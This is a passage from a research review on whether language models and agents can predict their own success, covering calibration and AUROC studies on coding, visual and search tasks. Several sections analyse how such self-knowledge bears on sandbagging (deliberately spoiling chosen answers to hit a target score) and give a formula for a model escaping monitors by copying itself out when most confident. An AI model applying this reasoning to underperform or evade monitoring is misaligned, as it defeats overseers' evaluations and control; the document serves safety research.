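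A model can have a good AUROC without being able to choose tactics. Recent donors are easier to win back than people who stopped giving ten years ago, so a model could use that difference to predict fairly well which letters will succeed, even if it gave the same estimate for every tactic with any one donor. To test tactic selection, a researcher would have to compare the model's estimates for different tactics on the same person or on similar people.

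### The right level and the right order

A model can be unable to hit a target score and still be able to choose the best tactic, because hitting the target requires accurate estimates of its success rates, while choosing a tactic only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of question, and a model's success rates on them are 30%, 45% and 25%, so that its honest score is 33%. If it estimates these rates at 80%, 90% and 75%, it expects to score 82%. To score 20%, it would answer about a quarter of the questions honestly and deliberately fail the rest, which would give it a score of only 8%. If the same figures were its actual and estimated success rates with three tactics, it would still choose the best one.

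Now suppose the model's estimates are 45%, 30% and 25%. They average 33%, so it would answer 60% of the questions honestly and hit its 20% target, apart from random variation. But if these were its estimates for the charity's three tactics, it would choose the story and lose 15 points.

At least one recent model roughly fits this second profile. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) asked models that accept both images and text to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average, close to its actual 87%. However, it predicted its lowest accuracy on searching high-resolution images, where its actual accuracy was 94%, one of its best results.

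Kim and Moon also trained some models to predict their own accuracy. On kinds of task that were not in the training, these models' predictions reflected their general level of accuracy, but the models identified the harder of two kinds only 48% to 68% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The tasks were visual and so very different from persuasion, but the result suggests that a developer could correct a model's overconfidence without making it better at choosing tasks or tactics.

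### When general knowledge is enough

A model that knows nothing about itself can still choose well if the same tactic works best for everyone. The value of self-knowledge is how much more often the model succeeds with its own best tactic than with the tactic that is best in general. The charity's model does best with figures. Self-knowledge adds nothing if most fundraisers also do best with figures, but it raises the model's success rate by 15 percentage points if most do best with a family's story.

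For ordinary tasks, the evidence suggests that a model could predict which tasks it will find harder mostly from knowing what is hard for models in general, with little knowledge specific to itself. Kim and Moon ranked kinds of visual task by the average accuracy of other models. This ranking identified the harder of two kinds for a given model 94% of the time (counting pairs with a wider gap more heavily). The 26 open models' own predictions did so 52% of the time.

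*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's predictions about itself with a different model's predictions about it. Llama3-70B, trained to predict which questions it would answer correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model given the same training, was right about Llama 78.2% of the time.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for self-knowledge in models' internal activity. Any two of the three models they compared were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, which leaves little room for self-knowledge to matter. When one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity predicted its success better than the other model's activity did on factual questions, but not on mathematical ones.

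Self-knowledge may matter more in persuasion. Much of what a language model has read about persuasion concerns people persuading people, and some of it may not apply to a model. A model has no childhood to recount, and readers who know that a machine wrote a letter may not be moved by its sympathy. Still, a model could allow for this by learning what works for language models in general, and would need self-knowledge only where it differed from other models. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, found that the best tactic varied with the model and the subject. But each model was persuading a copy of itself, so the differences between models may come from which tactics work on each model rather than which tactics each model uses well.

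### When trial and error is enough

A model that can make many attempts and see the results doesn't need to predict which tactic will work best. The charity's model could try the story on some former donors and figures on others, count the donations, and continue with whichever did better. If the true success rates were 30% for the story and 45% for figures, it would need about 55 letters of each kind for a 95% chance that figures came out ahead. The story letters would bring in about eight fewer donations than the letters with figures. That loss is small if the charity has 10,000 names on its list, but with 20 names the experiment would use up the whole list and might still give the wrong answer.

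The number of attempts needed rises quickly as the tactics' success rates get closer. To tell a success rate of 45% from one of 40% with the same reliability, the model would need more than 500 letters of each kind. A model that could already predict these rates would not need the trials, but choosing the better tactic would gain it only five extra donations per hundred letters.

A simple count is also enough only if one tactic is best for everybody. If accountants are persuaded by figures and grandparents by stories, the model has to learn which tactic suits which reader. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes a theory by Lieder and Griffiths that people choose how to solve problems in a similar way. They learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will work on problems with particular features, and weigh that against the time and effort it takes. In machine learning,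 choosing a tactic for each reader is a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees some features of the situation, picks an option, and finds out only how that option turned out. This method lets a model apply its experience to new readers, but it takes more attempts than finding a single best tactic.

Trial and error helps little when a negotiation happens only once or when a failed attempt spoils the next one. It also requires remembering earlier attempts. Xiao and colleagues observe that language models generally have no built-in record of their past performance, and they found that accurate predictions of success came from training on such records. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't count its own successes, so the charity can keep count and tell it which tactic to use.

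## Experiments on predicting success before a single task

To test whether a model can predict its own success, researchers show it a task, ask it to estimate its chance of success, and have it attempt the task in a separate conversation, so the estimate can't influence the result. After a few hundred tasks, they can compare the average estimate with the success rate and check whether the estimates were higher for the tasks the model solved. Researchers trained a model to make these estimates in the first large experiment, but in later ones they have mostly asked for estimates without that training.

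### Training a model to recognise what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it would answer a question correctly, without first proposing an answer. They added an extra output to the model to produce this number, because early trials showed no major advantage in having the model write a percentage. To train this output, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the correct estimate for that question was two thirds.

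On trivia questions that were not in the training data, their largest model had an AUROC of 0.86, and its estimates were well calibrated. They then tested it on other kinds of task. The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four kinds of task listed.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
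|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia was very good at distinguishing the sums it could do from those it couldn't, but its Brier score on arithmetic shows that its probabilities were far from accurate. On story completion, it gave low estimates for nearly every passage, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Most of its errors on unfamiliar tasks were underconfident, whereas later experiments have mostly found overconfidence. On the word problems, the broader training turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

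A model trained this way could usefully rank the questions on some unfamiliar tests by how likely it is to answer them correctly. It would have trouble hitting a target score on those tests, because its estimates would be too high or too low overall.

The model's estimates also rose when it was given relevant information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. When Kadavath and colleagues added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. On word problems, correct hints raised the estimate more than wrong ones, although wrong hints also raised it somewhat. These changes are sensible, but they don't require knowledge specific to the model, since the article would make the question easier for anyone.

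Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own strengths by training two models of the same size on different text. They compared the models' predictions on trivia questions that only one of them got right, 650 for model A and 826 for model B. Model A estimated its chance of answering correctly at 46% on average for the questions only it could answer and 41% for those only B could answer. Model B's averages were 48% for its own questions and 41% for A's. Each model's estimates therefore partly reflected its own strengths, but gaps of five and seven points are small when one model got every question right and the other got every question wrong.

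They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted its own results better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted model A's results equally well.

These models had learned only to continue text, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that models trained further on human feedback would be less well calibrated. The estimates also depended on a large set of graded answers. A model in ordinary use has no such extra output, so anyone who wants its estimate has to ask for it.

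### A percentage before each programming task

Barkan and colleagues presented three experiments at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In the first, models stated their chance of success on a task as a percentage before attempting it. The tasks were the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each problem gives the first line of a function, a description of what it should do and an example of its use, and the model writes the rest of the function.

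Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They switched off reasoning so that no model could solve a task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe predictions made without first reasoning through the task.

Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. The models in the original group all solved the same 271 tasks and all failed the same 193, so each one's true success rate was between 24% and 83%. GPT-4.1 gave itself a better than even chance on every task, including the 193 that the whole group failed.

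Most models could still tell, to some extent, which tasks they would solve. In the contract simulation, for example, GPT-4.1 at the best cut-off accepted about 20 percentage points more of the tasks it could do than of those it couldn't. The ROC curve plots these two percentages against each other for every cut-off. Since GPT-4.1's curve rises at most about 0.2 above the diagonal, the area under it (the AUROC) is at most about 0.68. If the curve has the usual bowed shape, the area is at least about 0.6.

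A model's highest estimates might be more trustworthy than the rest. In their companion post, Barkan and colleagues imagined a model that comes across weaknesses in the security around it and tries to copy itself out only when it is as confident as it ever gets. They used the Python tasks as stand-ins for the weaknesses. The probability that the model eventually escapes before its monitors catch it is

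P = 1 / (1 + m × (1 − f)/f × FPR/TPR)

Here f is the share of weaknesses the model can exploit, and m is the share of failed attempts that the monitors catch. TPR is the share of tasks the model can solve that get its highest estimate, and FPR is the same share for tasks it can't solve.

Barkan and colleagues chose the conditions so that a model with no self-knowledge would escape 5% of the time. For many of the real models, the figure was roughly 10%. The formula implies that such a model gave its highest estimate (100% for most models) about twice as often to a task it could solve as to one it couldn't. If it could solve half the tasks, about two thirds of its most confident predictions would be right.

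These figures have wide margins of error, since most models gave their highest estimate to only about 50 to 100 tasks. Three models gave theirs to seven or fewer tasks and succeeded at all of them, but that is too few to draw conclusions from. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that writing a Python function is rather different from writing code that a monitor won't notice.

In the Llama and GPT families, newer and more capable models did not tend to predict their success better, although the researchers had expected them to. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and AUROC appeared to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

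The evidence that Claude models are becoming better calibrated is stronger than the evidence that they are improving at discrimination. The companion post, which covered five models in each family, found a trend among Claude models only in the sandbagging simulation, where the level of the estimates matters most. When every model aimed for 70% of its own best score, the more capable Claude models missed by less, though still by a lot. Claude Opus 4, aiming for GPT-4.1's score, ended up well below GPT-4o mini and Llama Scout, two of the weakest models in the study.

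The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and developers have released several generations since. In the 2026 results described earlier, the models in *Blind Spots* were overconfident about command-line tasks, while GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its average on visual tasks almost exactly. Overconfidence is evidently not universal, but neither study repeats the Python experiment, so they don't show whether the Claude trend continued.

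### Ranking questions, and a comparison with people

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested whether models can rank questions by how hard they will find them, which a model could do without knowing its percentage chance of success on each one. The researchers divided 1,000 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from abstract algebra to business ethics, into groups of four and asked each model to sort every group from easiest to hardest for itself. They then gave the model each question separately and compared its predicted order with one based on its responses. Questions it answered correctly counted as easier than those it got wrong, and within each of these two categories, questions with shorter responses counted as easier.

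The score was the share of question pairs that a model put in the right order, so guessing would give 50%. The larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%. Models that reasoned before answering got 88.2% of the questions right, against 80.1% for comparable models without reasoning, but they were no better at ranking the questions, with averages of 68.3% and 68.7%.

However, the score depends mostly on predicting length rather than success. If a model gets 88% of the questions right and its mistakes are spread evenly, it will get both questions right or both wrong in about 79% of pairs, and length alone decides the order of those pairs. A model could therefore score 70% largely by knowing which questions take longer to answer, with very little idea of which answers will be wrong. Ezra and colleagues also counted replies in the wrong format as errors, which affected the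 smaller models more.

A score of 60% or 70% may be no worse than people would get. Barkan and colleagues describe a study by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), who asked people and language models to predict their success on trivia and on questions about hand-drawn pictures. The models were usually at least as good as the people at telling which questions they would get right. Their AUROCs were also similar to those on the Python tasks.

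This doesn't make the models' predictions more useful for hitting a target score. A person who tried to score exactly 35% on a hard test might also undershoot. Barkan and colleagues suggest comparing models with the small minority of people known to be well calibrated, which would be a more demanding standard. Their study has no human figure for the Python tasks because no one attempted them by hand.

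### Whether models act on their confidence

A model might estimate its chance of success poorly but still make sensible choices about what to attempt. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, tests this with Ackerman's Delegate Game, where a model can pass questions to a teammate. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, eight of 11 models chose well enough to improve the team's score by more than chance. On factual questions with short written answers, only two did.

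People seem to find it easier to say whether they know a fact than whether they could solve a problem. The models showed the opposite pattern. To find out why, the researchers made a multiple-choice version of the factual questions and a short-answer version of the science questions. Several models that had failed to predict their success on the original factual questions could do so on the multiple-choice version, and most models were much worse at predicting their success on the short-answer science questions. The form of the question evidently mattered more than the kind of knowledge.

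The team's score can also obscure a model's self-knowledge. GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet passed too many to their teammate. DeepSeek's model lost points because it changed some answers from right to wrong between the original test and the game. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between a model's choice to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly in the original test. Most models showed some self-knowledge by this measure in all four versions of the game, although the highest correlation was only 0.32.

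Even that may overstate how well models can predict their own success, because a model can do so partly by noticing things like the length of a question. After adjusting for several such clues, the researchers found that larger and newer models generally did better, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues found for the Llama and GPT families. However, GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

The disagreement about newer models may come from the design of the two experiments. In the Delegate Game, a model sees the whole question before deciding whether to answer, and if the question is multiple-choice, it may already have settled on an option. Its decision could then reflect confidence in that option. In the other experiment, a model can't so easily settle on a complete Python function before estimating its chance of success as a percentage.

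### Predicting oneself better than another model can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can predict their own behavior better than an observer who has seen their past behavior. Suppose someone has watched you order a hundred meals. If they can predict your next order as well as you can, your own prediction may rest only on the same record, but if you do better, you must have some other source of information.

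Researchers asked each model to predict something about its answer to a question without letting it answer first. A model might see the sequence 1, 4, 6 and have to say whether it would continue with an odd or an even number. It might also have to predict the second letter of its reply, or whether it would recommend the option that made more money. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning.

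Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues then trained a second model in the same way to predict the first. In the main comparison, GPT-4o learned to predict Llama 3.1 70B from examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions of itself were 17 percentage points more accurate, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. The researchers also changed a model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model, and its predictions followed the new behaviour. A model relying only on memorised facts about its old behaviour would not have adjusted its predictions.

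This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a high AUROC, which a model can get by predicting what is hard for everyone. But the experiment tested whether a model can predict its answer, which doesn't require predicting whether that answer will be right. A model might correctly predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia and still expect to get the question right. The closest equivalent experiment on predicting success is Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models, where the models had only a slight advantage in predicting their own success.

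The advantage also disappeared on longer answers. Binder and colleagues report that models struggled to predict their behaviour when this required reasoning about a long output, such as a story. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its reply. The training also didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by internally working out its answer and then reporting the property in question. That would help explain why models have trouble with predictions about long answers. A model can perhaps work out a number or a single letter in one step, but each word of a story depends on the words before it. A 30-line Python function is more like a story, so to predict whether it could write one correctly, a model would have to rely on a general sense of how hard the task looks.

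Without special training, models show little ability to predict their own behaviour. In another part of their benchmark, Ezra and colleagues asked models which words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models also misjudged which sensitive requests they would refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, and nearly all the models erred mostly by expecting to refuse requests that they then answered.

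The LessWrong report describes a test that does not ask the model for a prediction. Researchers told a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model would have to know what it had answered. In other runs, for comparison, they told it that its answer had been lost.

Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. Some of them may have done so without knowing their earlier answer. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, spread their probabilities more widely across the options when told to change, and this added randomness is enough to produce more changes. It doesn't explain the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which spread their probabilities less widely.

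### Knowledge that a model does not state

A model's internal activity may predict its success better than the estimate it gives when asked. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, which makes its prediction from a weighted sum of that activity. They choose the weights using questions where they already know whether the model succeeded. To predict success in advance, they record the activity after the model has read a question but before it starts to answer. Barkan and colleagues cite Cencerrado and colleagues' *No Answer Needed* (2025) as an example of this method.

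If a probe ranked the questions better than the model's own percentages did, the model's activity would contain information missing from its reply. Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest how large the difference could be. Their 2022 model predicted its success on Python functions with an AUROC of 0.88 after training on that kind of task and others, compared with a maximum of 0.68 for GPT-4.1 when simply asked. The two sets of Python tasks were different, and a high AUROC is easier to get when tasks vary more in difficulty. But when Kadavath and colleagues trained their model only on trivia, its AUROC on the same Python functions was 0.69, so much of the improvement came from learning about the model's results on that kind of task.

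Training on marked answers can teach a probe, or an extra output added to the model, that the model often gets questions about dates wrong, even if the model had not already linked dates with errors. This makes it hard to tell how much of this information the model already contained. A successful probe shows that a researcher with a record of the model's results can extract a good prediction, but not that the model could use that prediction to choose which questions to fail.

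Still, a model can act on internal confidence that it hasn't put into words, as Kumaran and colleagues found when they altered the activity associated with that confidence. Ashuach and colleagues' results on factual questions also suggest that at least some of the information is specific to the model.

Barkan and colleagues' sandbagging simulation used only the models' stated chances of success. If a model has more accurate information about its abilities than those percentages reflect, and can use it when choosing which answers to spoil, it might come closer to its target than the simulation suggests. How much closer depends on whether the information corrects estimates that are too high or too low overall, or only improves how the model ranks tasks by its chance of success.

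### Single attempts, short tasks and no stakes

A low AUROC may also be partly due to the tasks. Barkan and colleagues ran each model once on each Python problem, so they recorded a success or a failure even where the model's real chance was somewhere in between. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on half the tasks and a 40% chance on the rest, and knows which are which. Its predictions would be as accurate as possible, but its AUROC would be only 0.60, because it would often fail tasks in the first group and solve tasks in the second.

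Barkan and colleagues raise the similar possibility in their companion post that the easy and hard tasks in their benchmark are intrinsically difficult to tell apart. But chance can't account for most of the results. On 464 of the 1,140 tasks, about 41%, every model in the original group got the same result, which would almost never happen if success were close to a coin toss. The models therefore had plenty of consistent differences in difficulty to notice, although some may become apparent only when one writes the code. Difficulty telling the tasks apart wouldn't excuse the overconfidence either, since a model could still give every task an estimate close to its average success rate.

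Barkan and colleagues used a single prompt wording to get the percentages. They designed it to encourage careful estimates without telling the model to avoid overconfidence. A different wording might have produced lower percentages, which would have reduced the measured overconfidence without necessarily improving how the estimates ranked the tasks.

The prompt also warned of a very serious mistake, but the model faced no penalty for predicting wrongly and no reward for predicting well. People who say they are 90% sure often reconsider when offered a bet. Experiments in which the estimate leads to a decision with a reward or penalty could test whether language models do the same.

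The use of short tasks also limits the conclusions. A Python problem states everything the function has to do, and the model writes the function in a single reply. In a longer task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, the model may find after an hour that the obvious fix breaks something else. A prediction made at the start of such a task is likely to be worse, but the model will have many chances to revise it.

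## Experiments on agents predicting success during long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step it makes a tool call, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web, and sees the result before choosing the next one. These results give it more information about the task, so its later estimates of whether it will succeed should be better than its first. Three groups of researchers have tested whether agents' estimates do improve as they work.

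An agent whose estimates improved could abandon a risky plan before it failed. If it was aiming for a target score, it could finish a task before deciding whether to spoil its solution.

### Estimates while the work is under way

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source Python projects and developers later fixed. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its changes have to pass tests that it can't see. The researchers ran 499 of the tasks and allowed 70 tool calls on each, which was nearly always enough. They asked the agent after every call how likely it was to solve the problem with its remaining calls, and once more after it submitted its changes. They told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates and not its success, and that some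 tasks might be impossible.

No model could solve these long tasks in private reasoning before giving its first estimate, so the researchers could leave reasoning switched on. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, some with reasoning and some without. They expected estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. They also expected reasoning models to do better, because their training might have taught them to notice mistakes and change course.

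Most of the results contradicted both expectations. All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

Most of the OpenAI models became slightly better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. The Sonnet models also improved at first, but their AUROC later fell below its starting value. Their confidence had risen quickly on the tasks they went on to solve and slowly on the others. Suppose a model starts at 80% confidence on the tasks it will solve and 75% on those it will fail. After ten calls it might be at 95% and 80%, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. If its confidence on the second group then slowly rises to 93%,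 the model is more confident overall, but the difference between the groups almost disappears.

When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward, so the figures for every step cover all the tasks. The late fall in AUROC therefore doesn't come from easy tasks dropping out of the comparison.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence fell during the work. They used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, in which the average fix changes 107 lines of code across four files. Each attempt could take up to about 15 minutes. A second agent, running on the same model as the one doing the work, made the estimates. It could read the project's files but couldn't run code. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, it also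 saw a record of the first agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code).

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
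| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence fell on successful and unsuccessful attempts alike, and the averages for the two stayed within five points of each other, so the drop is weak evidence of growing realism. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), and by the three-quarter mark it was underconfident. Only Gemini's estimates became more informative, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64. The other two models were at 0.53 and 0.52 three quarters of the way through, which is close to guessing. Estimates may have fallen because half-finished work looks unfinished, whether or not it is going well. That would also explain why Claude's estimate rose from 17% to 61% once there was a complete patch to look at.

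### Changing direction

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, suggest why estimates made partway through a task are so uninformative. They gave five open-weight models questions that take a lot of searching to answer, and some expert-level exam questions, with up to 80 tool calls for each. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Averaged across models and benchmarks, the AUROC of these statements was no higher than 0.60 halfway through an attempt and below 0.70 at the 90% mark, but rose to 0.85 when the agent finished. At the halfway point, measures based on token probabilities did no better, nor did a combination of several measures.

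Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It started by searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. Its confidence fell to 55% as it tried other combinations of the clues, rose to 85% when it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, and reached 95% when it confirmed him as the answer. The early figures applied to searches that the agent soon abandoned, so they had little to do with whether it would succeed.

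On BrowseComp, an English-language search benchmark, 87% of attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes. For one model's attempts at questions of medium difficulty, confidence predicted success with an AUROC of 0.54 just before the last change and 0.82 five steps after it. Easy and hard questions showed the same pattern, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But the last change tends to come near the end of an attempt, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the change or the added evidence. An agent also can't know that a change will be its last.

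The wording of the question is another possible explanation. In the main experiment, the agents rated how likely their next step was to turn up useful information, not how likely they were to get the final answer right. This also makes the reported overconfidence at the halfway point, when average confidence was 77% and the success rate 31%, hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found the same late jump when they tried two other wordings on one model, both of which asked for the chance that continuing along the current path would lead to the correct answer. Those wordings are closer to asking about final success, but an agent that gives its current path a 20% chance might still expect to succeed by trying another.

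Li and colleagues had a second model watch another model's attempts for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model's warnings predicted the outcome better than the working agent's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.68 against 0.56). At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor (0.93 against 0.81). So the first half of an attempt contained some evidence of how it would turn out that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect.

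Programming agents change direction less often, perhaps because their commands alter files, which makes it harder to start again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, half the attempts contained a change, with an average of about two. The three models Li and colleagues tested there had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

This result is hard to reconcile with that of Kaddour and colleagues, who found that GPT's and Claude's predictions on programming tasks were close to guessing. The studies used different benchmarks and models, and only Li and colleagues took the estimates from the agent doing the work. The number of tasks was also small, so chance may have affected the results.

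### Judging finished work

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, seeing the finished patch didn't help models predict whether it would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate for its finished patches, but the actual rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these figures are very uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals are about as wide. The data suggest that seeing the patch was of little use, but they don't establish that it made the estimates worse, because none of the differences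 is statistically significant on its own.

One of the tasks was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task hard.

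Always answering 50% would have beaten every set of estimates in the study. It gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and the best score was 0.26.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models overrated patches because they had written them. On 25 of the tasks, both GPT and Gemini preferred GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more tasks than Gemini in the full set, so the ratings may reflect a real difference in quality. If so, the models could judge which of them was more capable, though they were far too optimistic about both.

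Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.85 for finished work is much higher than any of these. Some of the difference may come from the type of task. The answer to a search question can be checked against the clues, and a headmaster who fits every clue is probably the right one, whereas a patch can look right and still fail a hidden test. But the AUROC was also between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end of the command-line tasks, so programming is not always hard to judge. The agents on those tasks could run commands and see what happened, while Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents could only read. This difference is probably more important, though neither study varied it on its own.

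Barkan and colleagues' results lie between the two. Their agents had done the work themselves and could run code. For four of the ten models, estimates made after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than estimates made after the first tool call. AUROC had been falling for several of the Sonnet models, but it recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on what they had submitted.

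Across the three studies, estimates made partway through a task predicted the outcome poorly for most models, and average confidence was usually too high. The findings differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a task and on how much finishing it helps an agent judge whether it succeeded. If finishing helps as much as Li and colleagues found, an agent could underperform quite selectively by completing every task and then spoiling some of the answers it was confident in. If Kaddour and colleagues' figures hold instead, it would often spoil a patch that would have failed anyway.

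### Looking for bugs, and rescaling

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make the reviews of finished patches more realistic by telling the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line patch meant to make a library catalogue display a new identifier. An agent told to look for bugs correctly noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

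Across all tasks, this instruction reduced overconfidence from 39 to 26 points for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. Expected calibration error fell by 28% for GPT, about 20% for Gemini and 35% for Claude, but each review cost roughly twice as much.

These improvements could have come from better judgement or just from lower estimates. When most patches fail, making a reviewer more pessimistic will improve its calibration. To separate the two explanations, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on patches that passed and patches that failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instruction lowered the average estimate by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed. The model had become more pessimistic about both groups, and its AUROC didn't improve.

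Kaddour and colleagues also corrected GPT's original estimates using the record of its results. Their method, Platt scaling, replaces each estimate s with

σ(As + B)

where σ again converts any number into a probability, and A and B are two constants chosen to fit those results. Changing B moves all the estimates up or down, and changing A spreads them out or squeezes them together. GPT's estimates were nearly 40 points too high and the bug-finding instruction took off about 12, while Platt scaling could take off the right amount. It reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

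Platt scaling with a positive A leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.58, and the figure of 0.01 is not evidence of near-perfect self-knowledge. Because the estimates barely distinguish patches that will pass from those that will fail, the fitted curve is nearly flat and assigns every patch a probability close to the average success rate of 35%. The 0.01 figure would probably also be worse on new tasks, because the success rate in a fresh sample of 100 would typically differ by about five points through chance alone.

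The bug-finding instruction may also have improved Gemini's and Claude's judgement. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, while Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.57 and Claude's to 0.64. Neither difference was statistically significant, so confirming the improvement would require a larger experiment.

Asking a second model would not have corrected the optimism. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure, with 50% as the dividing line) on 87% of the tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so the shared prediction was nearly always success. When the models reviewed the finished patches for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks but were right on 38% of those.

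### How much of the overconfidence comes from faulty tests

An agent can seem overconfident because the benchmark wrongly marks correct work as a failure. For example, an agent might reasonably estimate a 90% chance of success and fix the problem properly, but still fail the hidden tests.

Both programming benchmarks have this fault. Engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), choosing ones that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

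That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If an agent had solved all of them and the tests had rejected every solution, about 16 percentage points of its measured overconfidence in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment would be due to faulty tests. The true effect is probably smaller. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes a small check in which the projects' maintainers reviewed patches for 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one of them. METR mainly found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests, so the recorded success rates are too high by the maintainers' standards.

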